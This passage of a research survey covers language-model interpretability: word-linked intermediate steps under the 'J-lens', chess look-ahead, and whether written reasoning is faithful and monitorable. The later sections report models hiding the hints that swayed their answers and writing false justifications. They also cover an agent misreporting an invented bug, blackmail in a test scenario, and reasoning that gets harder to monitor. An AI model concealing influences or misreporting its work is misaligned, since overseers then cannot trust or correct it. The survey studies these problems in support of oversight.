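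The network could then compute in parallel that the question is about France and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two vectors. Replacing France with China would give $v_{\text{China}} + d_{\text{capital}}$, which is close to Beijing, without the model ever looking up a capital. Even more simply, the vectors for France and Paris may be so similar that changing one also changes the other.

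Both explanations predict that swapping the bridge and swapping the answer would work about equally well at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge was more effective in the middle layers and took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both explanations. The comparison included only trials where the swap succeeded, so either explanation could still hold for some questions. Neither explanation easily accounts for the arithmetic, where 42 is not the sum of 21 and some general direction for "doubled", or for the change from "coming" to "morning" in the couplet.

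Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia then repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens calculated from 25 short prompts. Swapping words that appeared in the lens had a weak effect on what the model reported. The results for questions in other languages and for text with spelling mistakes resembled Anthropic's. On two-hop questions, swapping the bridge had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that Qwen could answer only easy questions, whose bridges and answers were related, as France and Paris may be. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed altogether, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

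Nanda still concludes that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens can partly read it. But the experiments that failed or gave unclear results on Qwen are the most relevant to multi-step reasoning. For those experiments, the evidence still comes mainly from Claude models, whose weights outside researchers cannot examine.

### Models that repeat their layers

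In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments on the same Qwen model and on two models that reuse their layers. One, a larger version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters, ran its 48 layers four times. The other, Geiping and colleagues' Huginn, repeated its block of four layers 16 times.

| Model | Two-hop questions right without a swap | Bridge swaps that gave the expected answer | Same test of one concept in many uses |
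|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 57 of 90 | 47 of 90 | 80 of 192 |
| Ouro | 43 of 90 | 26 of 90 | 73 of 192 |
| Huginn | 25 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 25 of 192 |

Qwen's results are close to Claude's, so word-linked vectors affect answers outside Anthropic's models too. This does not settle Nanda's doubt about Qwen's two-hop reasoning, because a swap that brought in the answer along with the bridge would also count as a success. Huginn's figures are low partly because it could answer few of the questions to begin with.

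Wang and Reid saw a bridge form in Ouro when they used the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". During the first pass through the layers, the lens showed only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in the second pass and remained in the third and fourth. For an easier question about the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first pass.

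A concept does not always depend solely on its word-linked vector. When Wang and Reid made the many-uses swap only in Ouro's second pass, it succeeded in 21% of trials, and when they repeated it in every pass from the second onwards, it succeeded in 38%. In trials where the single swap failed, the replacement answer typically rose to seventh place in the model's ranking and then fell to 44th, while the original answer returned to first. Later passes had recomputed the original concept from the rest of the context. Removing the vector for a concept in the prompt left 72% of Qwen's correct answers unchanged, while removing the vector for an unrelated word changed none of them.

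How word-like the activations are may depend on how developers train the model, as it probably did for Zou and colleagues' latent steps. Developers trained Ouro to predict the next token at the end of every pass. A sum of up to 50 word-linked vectors accounted for 21.5% of the variation in its activations, compared with 10.2% for Huginn and 4.3% for Qwen. Wang and Reid's comparison cannot show that the training caused this difference, because the three models also differ in size and design.

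### Concepts, vocabulary and sentences

Anthropic's summary compares the J-space to the way some people "think in words". The comparison fits single concepts much better than sentences. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show whether the network has connected them into the statement that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues call this the "bag of concepts" limitation and think the model may well organise the concepts in ways the lens cannot detect. The experiments here neither rule out inner sentences nor require them. The network needs only the concept "spider" and an indication that the question is about legs to get to "8".

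Even a single word in a reading may not correspond to a single word in the network. After Claude read "shark" at the start of a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed mainly animal words, including many that had not yet appeared in the list. With lists of unrelated words, the readings included only about six of the words already read at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. The group of animal words therefore seems to represent the category "animals", which the lens can display only as a list of its members.

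The lens covers only single tokens, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on a language model, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Nanda thinks a network would benefit from one consistent direction for any concept that many of its computations use, whether or not the vocabulary has a word for it. Many of these directions may lie close to the vectors for words because the model sometimes has to output those words.

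Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, so the lens can be used to look for more complex concepts in Chinese. When Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed phrases meaning "what does this mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia then pushed the activations away from these phrases while the model replied to puns. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the altered model praised eggs as a breakfast instead of responding to the joke. These results are preliminary, and the change may just have disrupted the model, but they suggest that a lens with a mainly English vocabulary could miss a step such as "work out what this means", because no single token names it.

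Another comparison suggests that the directions the network uses lie near the word-linked vectors but do not coincide with them. In the middle layers of Claude, the feed-forward networks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also measured directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into recurring components without reference to the vocabulary. In the earlier of these layers, the feed-forward networks amplified the components best aligned with the J-space even more strongly than they amplified the J-lens vectors.

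### Whether the method guarantees its result

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the whole approach. The J-lens selects activations by their effect on what the model may output, so whatever it finds will be reportable. If researchers then define the important contents of the network as the reportable ones, no result could count against them. Hoel calls this "strict dependency", because the prediction and the evidence for it come from the same source. He mainly criticizes the claim that the J-space resembles the global workspace of some theories of consciousness, but his objection also applies to the question of whether the silent steps are word-like.

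It clearly applies to the experiments on reports. In one, Claude thought of a sport and then named it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the remaining parts did so in 5%. The difference is hardly surprising, since the J-space consists of vectors chosen for their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some relationship between the lens and reports because of how the lens is built.

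The results on reasoning do not follow from the definition in the same way. The vector for "ant" makes a model more likely to say "ant", but the definition does not imply that it will make the model say "6". Hoel asks how reportable information could fail to be involved in reasoning. The line-length experiment gives one answer, since exchanging the counts changed the length Claude reported but not where it broke the line. A reportable version of some information can therefore exist apart from the version the model uses for the task. Only an experiment can show whether a silent step uses the reportable version, and the bridge swaps show that it does for many two-hop questions.

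Hoel suggests that the J-space may only be the network's gradual conversion of its internal state into output. That suggestion fits the last few layers, where the lens mostly shows the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that they placed the boundary before those layers partly after seeing the results. But it does not explain why "spider" or 21 should determine the answer when the model wrote neither. Hoel accepts that reportable representations may help with multi-step reasoning.

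Hoel also discusses how stable the word-linked vectors are across layers. In Sonnet 4.5, their arrangement relative to one another stayed similar through a long middle block of layers and differed in the early and late ones. Hoel considers this pattern one of the few findings that did not follow automatically from the method, and cites an early analysis of open models in which the pattern was absent. Nanda's group did find blocks in Qwen, but they were less distinct, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. Models may therefore differ in how many layers a concept keeps the same form for.

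Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction that goes beyond the definition. If silent steps consist of things the model could say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change its steps even when nobody interrupts it. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, they asked it for a progress report in conversations where an AI agent had invented a software bug. Training reduced its average dishonesty from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the vectors for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

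The removal undid only part of the improvement on a second test of deception. Nanda points out that several theories of how language models work could have suggested this kind of training, so its success is only weak evidence for the J-space in particular. Removing the vector for a word like "honest" may also make the model less likely to write that word, which could affect the rest of the reply.

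Hoel's argument is strongest against the broader conclusion that all silent steps are word-like. A method that searches only for word-linked vectors cannot find a step that has no such vector. The bridge swaps failed on 30% of the two-hop questions for the two larger Claude models, and the lens alone cannot show why. The models may have used a representation unrelated to any word, or the vector for the bridge word may have poorly matched the vector they used.

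## What a model does without word-like steps

Researchers can change or remove a model's word-linked vectors and see what it can still do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Spanish, line breaks and grammar

In the first experiment, the model read a short passage in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. It then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or check the passage for a change of language. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question:

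| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (after the insertion of a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

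Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question in essentially every trial and had little effect on the last two. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all the tasks, so a word-linked vector can be present even when the model's task does not depend on it.

The experiment shows that the continuation did not depend on the vector the model used to name the language when asked. The model may still have represented the language in some other way, since the passage remained in Spanish and its words and grammar gave plenty of evidence about how to continue.

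The line-width experiment is stronger in this respect because the researchers swapped the counts at every token position and the line breaks still did not move. The experiment used 11 passages and three tasks, which were to continue the text, state the length of a line, and give only the first letter of the count. For one passage, the model answered "F", for "forty-six", and the swap changed this to "S". Number words appeared at more positions in the first-letter task than when the model had to state the number, although the first-letter answer contained no number.

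Swapping the two numbers' vectors did not move the line break, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap changes little if the activation contains hardly any of either vector. The more important finding is that the model kept track of the width while the lens showed no number. This was not because the lens is generally unable to read these numbers, since it could read the count in the same passages when a question required it.

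Tests of grammar and spelling gave similar results. One passage needed an adjective next, and the model supplied "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear, at three positions, when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" and continued other passages in the right tense, but few or no lens readings named the spelling or the tense.

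Gurnee and colleagues checked whether information about tense was present in some other form by building a probe for it and removing the probe's J-space part. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When they told the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, "past" rose in the ranking, but the probe's reading hardly moved. The model therefore represents the tense of a text separately from the word for that tense. A probe cannot show that the model uses this representation, but something other than the word must have kept its continuations in the right tense.

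Much of the information outside the J-space seems to be of this sort. At most about 15% of the components that a sparse autoencoder found, excluding those that mainly triggered the next word, were closely aligned with a few word-linked vectors. Typical components that weren't aligned this way responded to the first digit of a page range in a citation, or to section headings in academic papers.

### Removing the strongest word-linked vectors

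Gurnee and colleagues also tried a broader intervention. At every token position and in each of a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed them from the activation. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could simply have stopped it from writing its answer. They then tested the model on 14 tasks. Twelve of them divided as follows:

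| Nearly unaffected, even with the widest range of layers | Well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions without answer options (TriviaQA) |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Summarising |
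| Picking the odd one out | Translating |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, with and without written steps. Without the strongest contents of its J-space, the model's performance fell much less when it could write out the steps. The researchers suggest that the text holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. The model still had to work out each next step from the text, but it could often do this without those contents.

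The removal usually changed the predicted next word in ordinary text much less often than it changed answers to two-hop questions. The exceptions tended to be words that depended on something the model had to infer from the whole passage, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model wrote something fluent but generic.

Anthropic's summary for general readers lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that do not involve the J-space. This fits the results on the multiple-choice exam, which requires a great deal of stored knowledge, but not those on TriviaQA, where the model also has to recall facts and did badly. One difference is that a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model has to recognise it but not produce it. The other tasks on which performance held up also required only a judgement, a choice or a piece of text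 already in the prompt, while most of those on which it fell required the model to generate something new.

The removal may also have deleted the answers to some trivia questions, not just the steps leading to them. Networks often retrieve facts about a person or thing before using them, as Pythia did when it retrieved Michael Jordan's sport while processing his name. At that point the answer is not yet a likely next token, so the rule that spared likely next tokens would not have protected it. Poor results on TriviaQA therefore do not show that recalling a single fact requires a word-like intermediate step.

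Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that the model could still do without the J-space "automatic", by analogy with what people do without deliberate attention. The analogy is loose. Performance collapsed on translation, which is a well-practised skill for a language model, but held up on picking the odd one out, which requires some idea of what the other items have in common. The researchers accept that they cannot predict which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not need it. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks do not need the J-space.

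The experiment also left part of the J-space intact, since it removed only ten of the 25 or so word-linked vectors in a typical activation. The tasks the model could still do may have relied on some of the others. There is better evidence that two-hop questions depend on word-linked vectors, because swapping individual bridges gave results that agree with this one.

### Adding 36 and 59

Besides the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Their attribution graph showed two parallel routes. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

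When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of a carried 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add by whatever method gave the right next token. The model can state a rule for adding, but it adds by a different method, so its ability to add is implicit in Polanyi's sense. A person may similarly give a textbook reason for something she did by habit.

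Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens to examine addition features of this kind. One was active when a sum ended in 95. It responded to two groups of number tokens, those ending in 5 and those whose last two digits were near 95, and it promoted the numbers in both groups. The lens can therefore partly read such intermediate results, but each is a pattern across many numbers, and no single number word stands for "near 92" or "ends in 5".

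A single calculation can mix both kinds of step. For "(4+17)*2+7=", the lens showed 21 and 42 in Sonnet 4.5, as it had in Opus 4.5. It also showed the word "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping out the vector for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. The model apparently did the first addition outside the J-space, and only the result was word-linked.

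### Looking ahead in chess

A network can work through a problem in steps without using words. The clearest evidence comes from chess-playing networks that have never processed a sentence. Conventional chess programs search by trying out moves and replies on an internal board and comparing the resulting positions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without searching, using 10 million games in which Stockfish, a strong conventional program, had evaluated the possible moves. Their network estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one it rates highest.

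The chess network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, but only about 2,300 against other programs. It learned from data that Stockfish had produced by searching, but it did not search in this way itself when it played. The rating does not show whether it recognised good moves from the look of the position or worked through possible continuations within a forward pass.

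Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this question in a similar network. They used the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with the program's search switched off. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It had a Lichess rating above 2,600 with one forward pass per position.

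"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice before any piece moves there.

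To test this, they altered each position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in this example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10. For a move with a probability of 50%, this means

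$$\frac{e^{-1.88}}{1 + e^{-1.88}} \approx 13\%$$

Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and usually did far more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe could not have worked out the moves by itself.

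These results are good evidence that Leela's network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

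Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that a chess network considers more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles with more than one promising line, disturbing the squares used by one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' turns, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. A probe could rarely identify the seventh move correctly, which suggests that this is close to the network's limit. The results also depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether checkmate was near or successive moves landed on the same square. A general procedure for looking ahead would probably vary less.

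Even when Leela finds the right continuation, it may play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In a tournament between these shortened versions, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 2,268 after the last, with more than half of the improvement in the final two layers.

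In 8,648 difficult puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Most of these solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. Jenner's tests still found evidence of looking ahead in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Much of the shift away from the winning move came from the last feed-forward layer. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network chose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Its final choice therefore depends on both looking ahead and a general tendency toward the kinds of moves that are usually good, which sometimes overrides the move found by looking ahead.

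Leela, a chess network, shows that a transformer can perform several dependent steps without language. Those steps are still related to the network's output, because they are themselves possible moves. Leela scores each move from the activations at the move's starting and ending squares, so Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves there. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may similarly be convenient for a language model to hold intermediate results in a form close to tokens, since its only output is tokens. They predict that models able to generate images might also develop visual intermediate steps.

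### What an incomplete lens leaves open

If the J-lens shows no word for a step, the word may be longer than one token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second tool, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word but stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages, then adjusted the average to make it distinctive of that word.

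In one test, the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens did not. On a larger set of two-hop questions, the J-lens became much less successful as the name of the bridge entity grew longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Some steps that seem to lack a word under the J-lens are therefore word-like.

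This problem affects some of the evidence more than the rest. "Past", "adjective" and the line lengths all appeared in the lens when a question called for them, so there is good evidence that the model uses knowledge of grammar and line width without a word-like intermediate step. The evidence for continuing a passage in the right language is weaker, because the language's name was present and the swap left the passage itself unchanged. The two routes for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku show intermediate results that no single number word could express, but the attribution graph that revealed them describes a substitute network.

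Other calculations with numbers are harder to judge. In the test of one concept across many uses, swapping countries at normal strength worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words worked in none of 48. The number swaps could have failed because the model calculates outside the J-space or because the lens's vectors for number words poorly match the model's own.

It is also unclear whether models recall single facts without word-like steps. A network that looks up a fact directly from a name may need no intermediate step, but such lookups can happen in early layers, which the J-lens cannot read. These experiments also don't show a language model joining two unrelated facts without a word-like intermediate step. Such a case is most likely to be found among the two-hop questions on which the J-lens swap failed. A first test could repeat those swaps with the template lens to see how many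 still fail.

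## When written reasoning does the work and when it only accompanies it

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." The text would look the same whether the model needed to write the two partial products to reach 408, or could have given 408 straight away and wrote out the working only because its training rewarded answers that include it.

Written reasoning does the work when the answer depends on what the text contains. It only accompanies the answer when the model would have given the same answer whatever the text contained. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call these roles computation and rationalisation. If a model reads a question $x$, writes a text $t$ and then gives an answer $a$, the text does some of the work when

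$$p(a \mid x, t) \ne p(a \mid x, t')$$

for a text $t'$ with different content. The difference can be of any size, so a text may do all of the work, some of it or none.

Even when a model depends on its written steps, they can leave out something that influenced them. A model can also describe a method it did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

### Interfering with the text

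Researchers find out what a text contributes by changing it and checking the answer. Applied to the multiplication, the usual tests look like this:

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result if the answer depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Demands an answer after "17 × 20 = 340" | More wrong answers |
| Insert an error | Changes 68 to 78 | The model answers 418 |
| Paraphrase | Writes "twenty seventeens make 340", and so on | No change, unless the exact wording mattered |
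| Replace with filler | Puts dots in place of the working | More wrong answers |
| Resample a sentence | Has the model write the second sentence again many times and continue from each version | The answer varies with what the new sentence says |

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If the model still writes 408 after reading the incorrect 78, it may have ignored the working, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. If it answers correctly from half the text, it did not need the other half, but it may still use that half when it is there.

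A changed answer can also be misleading, because the model would rarely have written the edited text itself and may be reacting to how odd it is. Resampling reduces this problem because the model writes every replacement.

### The experiments of 2023

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used all of these tests except resampling on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. To insert errors, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. This also changed the algebra answers most often.

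On one set of logic questions, written reasoning often changed the model's answer but hardly raised its accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so the model does not seem to have relied on the exact wording.

Lanham's group also found that, on most question sets, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning. In a separate test on addition, the written reasoning mattered more as the sums got longer and less as the models got bigger.

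Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by making (A) the right option in every worked example, or by adding that the user thought a certain answer was correct. Accuracy over 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the favoured answer, and only one mentioned the part of the prompt that favoured it.

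In one question from Turpin's experiment, the model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. With an ordinary prompt, it wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and called the sentence plausible. When the examples in the prompt all had (A) as the answer and (A) stood for "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and called the sentence implausible. The explanation does not mention the pattern in the examples, but it may still have helped to produce the answer, since a model that has just written that the phrase belongs to another sport is more likely to conclude that the sentence is implausible. The experiment shows that the pattern affected the answer without being mentioned, but not whether it did so through the written explanation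 or independently of it.

Later work suggests that the effect of written reasoning depends heavily on the kind of task. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written steps gave large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. The gains were often negligible on questions that mostly test knowledge, which is expected if a model can retrieve a fact in a forward pass. On some puzzles where deliberation makes people do worse, written steps also lowered the models' accuracy, so the text affected the answers there too.

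### Which sentences affect the answer

Developers train reasoning models to write long solutions before they answer, and a solution to one problem may run to hundreds of sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that mattered to the final answer. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, in the second case writing a new sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers, focusing on continuations in which the new sentence meant something different.

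In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary digits, so the model first multiplied five by four and got 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front of the number does not count, so the right answer is 19. The model corrected itself after writing a sentence that proposed converting the number to decimal to check. When other sentences replaced that one, the model was much more likely to finish with 20.

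In the study, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have more effect than sentences that carried out a calculation. But a calculation can matter and still have a small measured effect, because the effect was measured by resampling. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will usually do the arithmetic correctly, so each resample produces the same content. The study covered only mathematics problems and fairly small open models.

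A model may also restate content that an experimenter has removed from its reasoning. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the content stopped reappearing. Important planning statements tended to come back, but removing them completely had large effects. Other sentences made little difference. In a test scenario where a model could resort to blackmail, its sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether it did. This suggests that those sentences mostly accompanied the decision rather than causing it, even though they read like a motive.

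Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that read the results a model has already written and carry them into the next step. The text then functions as memory. In a counting task, for example, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

### Hints that a model uses and does not mention

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied Turpin's question in reasoning models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so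 the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

When Chen's group rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article on this research, describes this result.

The experiment changes the prompt but does not edit the written reasoning, so it cannot show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer in the other 75% or 61% of cases. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can affect which considerations the model writes down, which then lead to the answer. In the second case, the written reasoning affects the answer even though it omits the hint. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to keep the reasoning and remove the hint. Macar's group did this and found that unmentioned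 hints had a gradual, cumulative influence on the reasoning, and that this influence persisted after the hint was removed. Exame reports a similar result from Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

Some omissions from written reasoning are harmless. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The text is then an incomplete record of the computation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore care less about completeness than about monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the text what they need to know about the model's behaviour.

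Nor does every hinted answer come from the hint. Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the proportions of hinted answers in the two conditions, the effect of the hint and the share of hinted answers it accounts for are

$$TE = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two-thirds. In the remaining third of cases, the model would have chosen that answer anyway, so there is no influence from the hint to disclose.

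Chance makes the problem worse because even when a hint has no effect, random variation will make $p_1$ exceed $p_0$ for about half of the questions, and the model will seem to have concealed an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to check that the effect is real and the other 12 to measure it. With this correction, an apparent decline in one model's monitorability late in training turned out to be noise.

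Hints that take effort to use give a different result. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints that the models had to calculate or decode. When a model needed written steps to use such a hint, those steps almost always appeared in its reasoning. A remark about a professor's opinion requires no working out, so it can influence a model in a single forward pass without appearing in its written reasoning.

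### OpenAI's findings in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI still described the reasoning of current models as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed among its main findings that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The measurements use tests that the company had introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its reasoning and answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies two rates:

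$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the proportion of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR is the proportion of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90% scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), and one that flags everything scores zero because its TNR is zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter reasoning than Sol and more often writing almost none. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length from both models. So on many tasks Astra writes less reasoning than Sol, but the reasoning it does write is no less reliable.

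Two tests did not fit this pattern, one about destructive actions and one, called Patient Opinion, that used health questions. The experimenters' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even long reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. This resembles Turpin's result, but with a far more capable model. In Patient Opinion, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Astra had the information when it wrote its answer, so its absence from the reasoning does not mean that Astra couldn't report it.

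OpenAI also ran Astra with its reasoning switched off. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models could without reasoning, including some that require an immediate number, with no working in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the length of task it could manage without written reasoning had grown about tenfold. Written reasoning may still improve results on such tasks, but it is no longer necessary for them.

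OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The researchers measured two stand-ins for monitorability rather than monitorability itself, and they call both imperfect. The first is how well a model performs without written reasoning, and the second is how well it can control what its reasoning looks like when told to. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve performance without written reasoning.

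Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. The finding is important because nearly all progress in the first stage of training consists of lowering this number. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two, although some of that evidence comes from OpenAI's own study.

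One plausible reason is that writers leave out steps, and a model has to work them out internally to predict the next word. Karmim's models had to do this when a sentence left out the friend's name.

OpenAI concludes that as models become more capable, they will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. AISI came to a similar view in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), after testing models before their release. Both are judgements about a trend seen across few generations of models, and developers can influence it.

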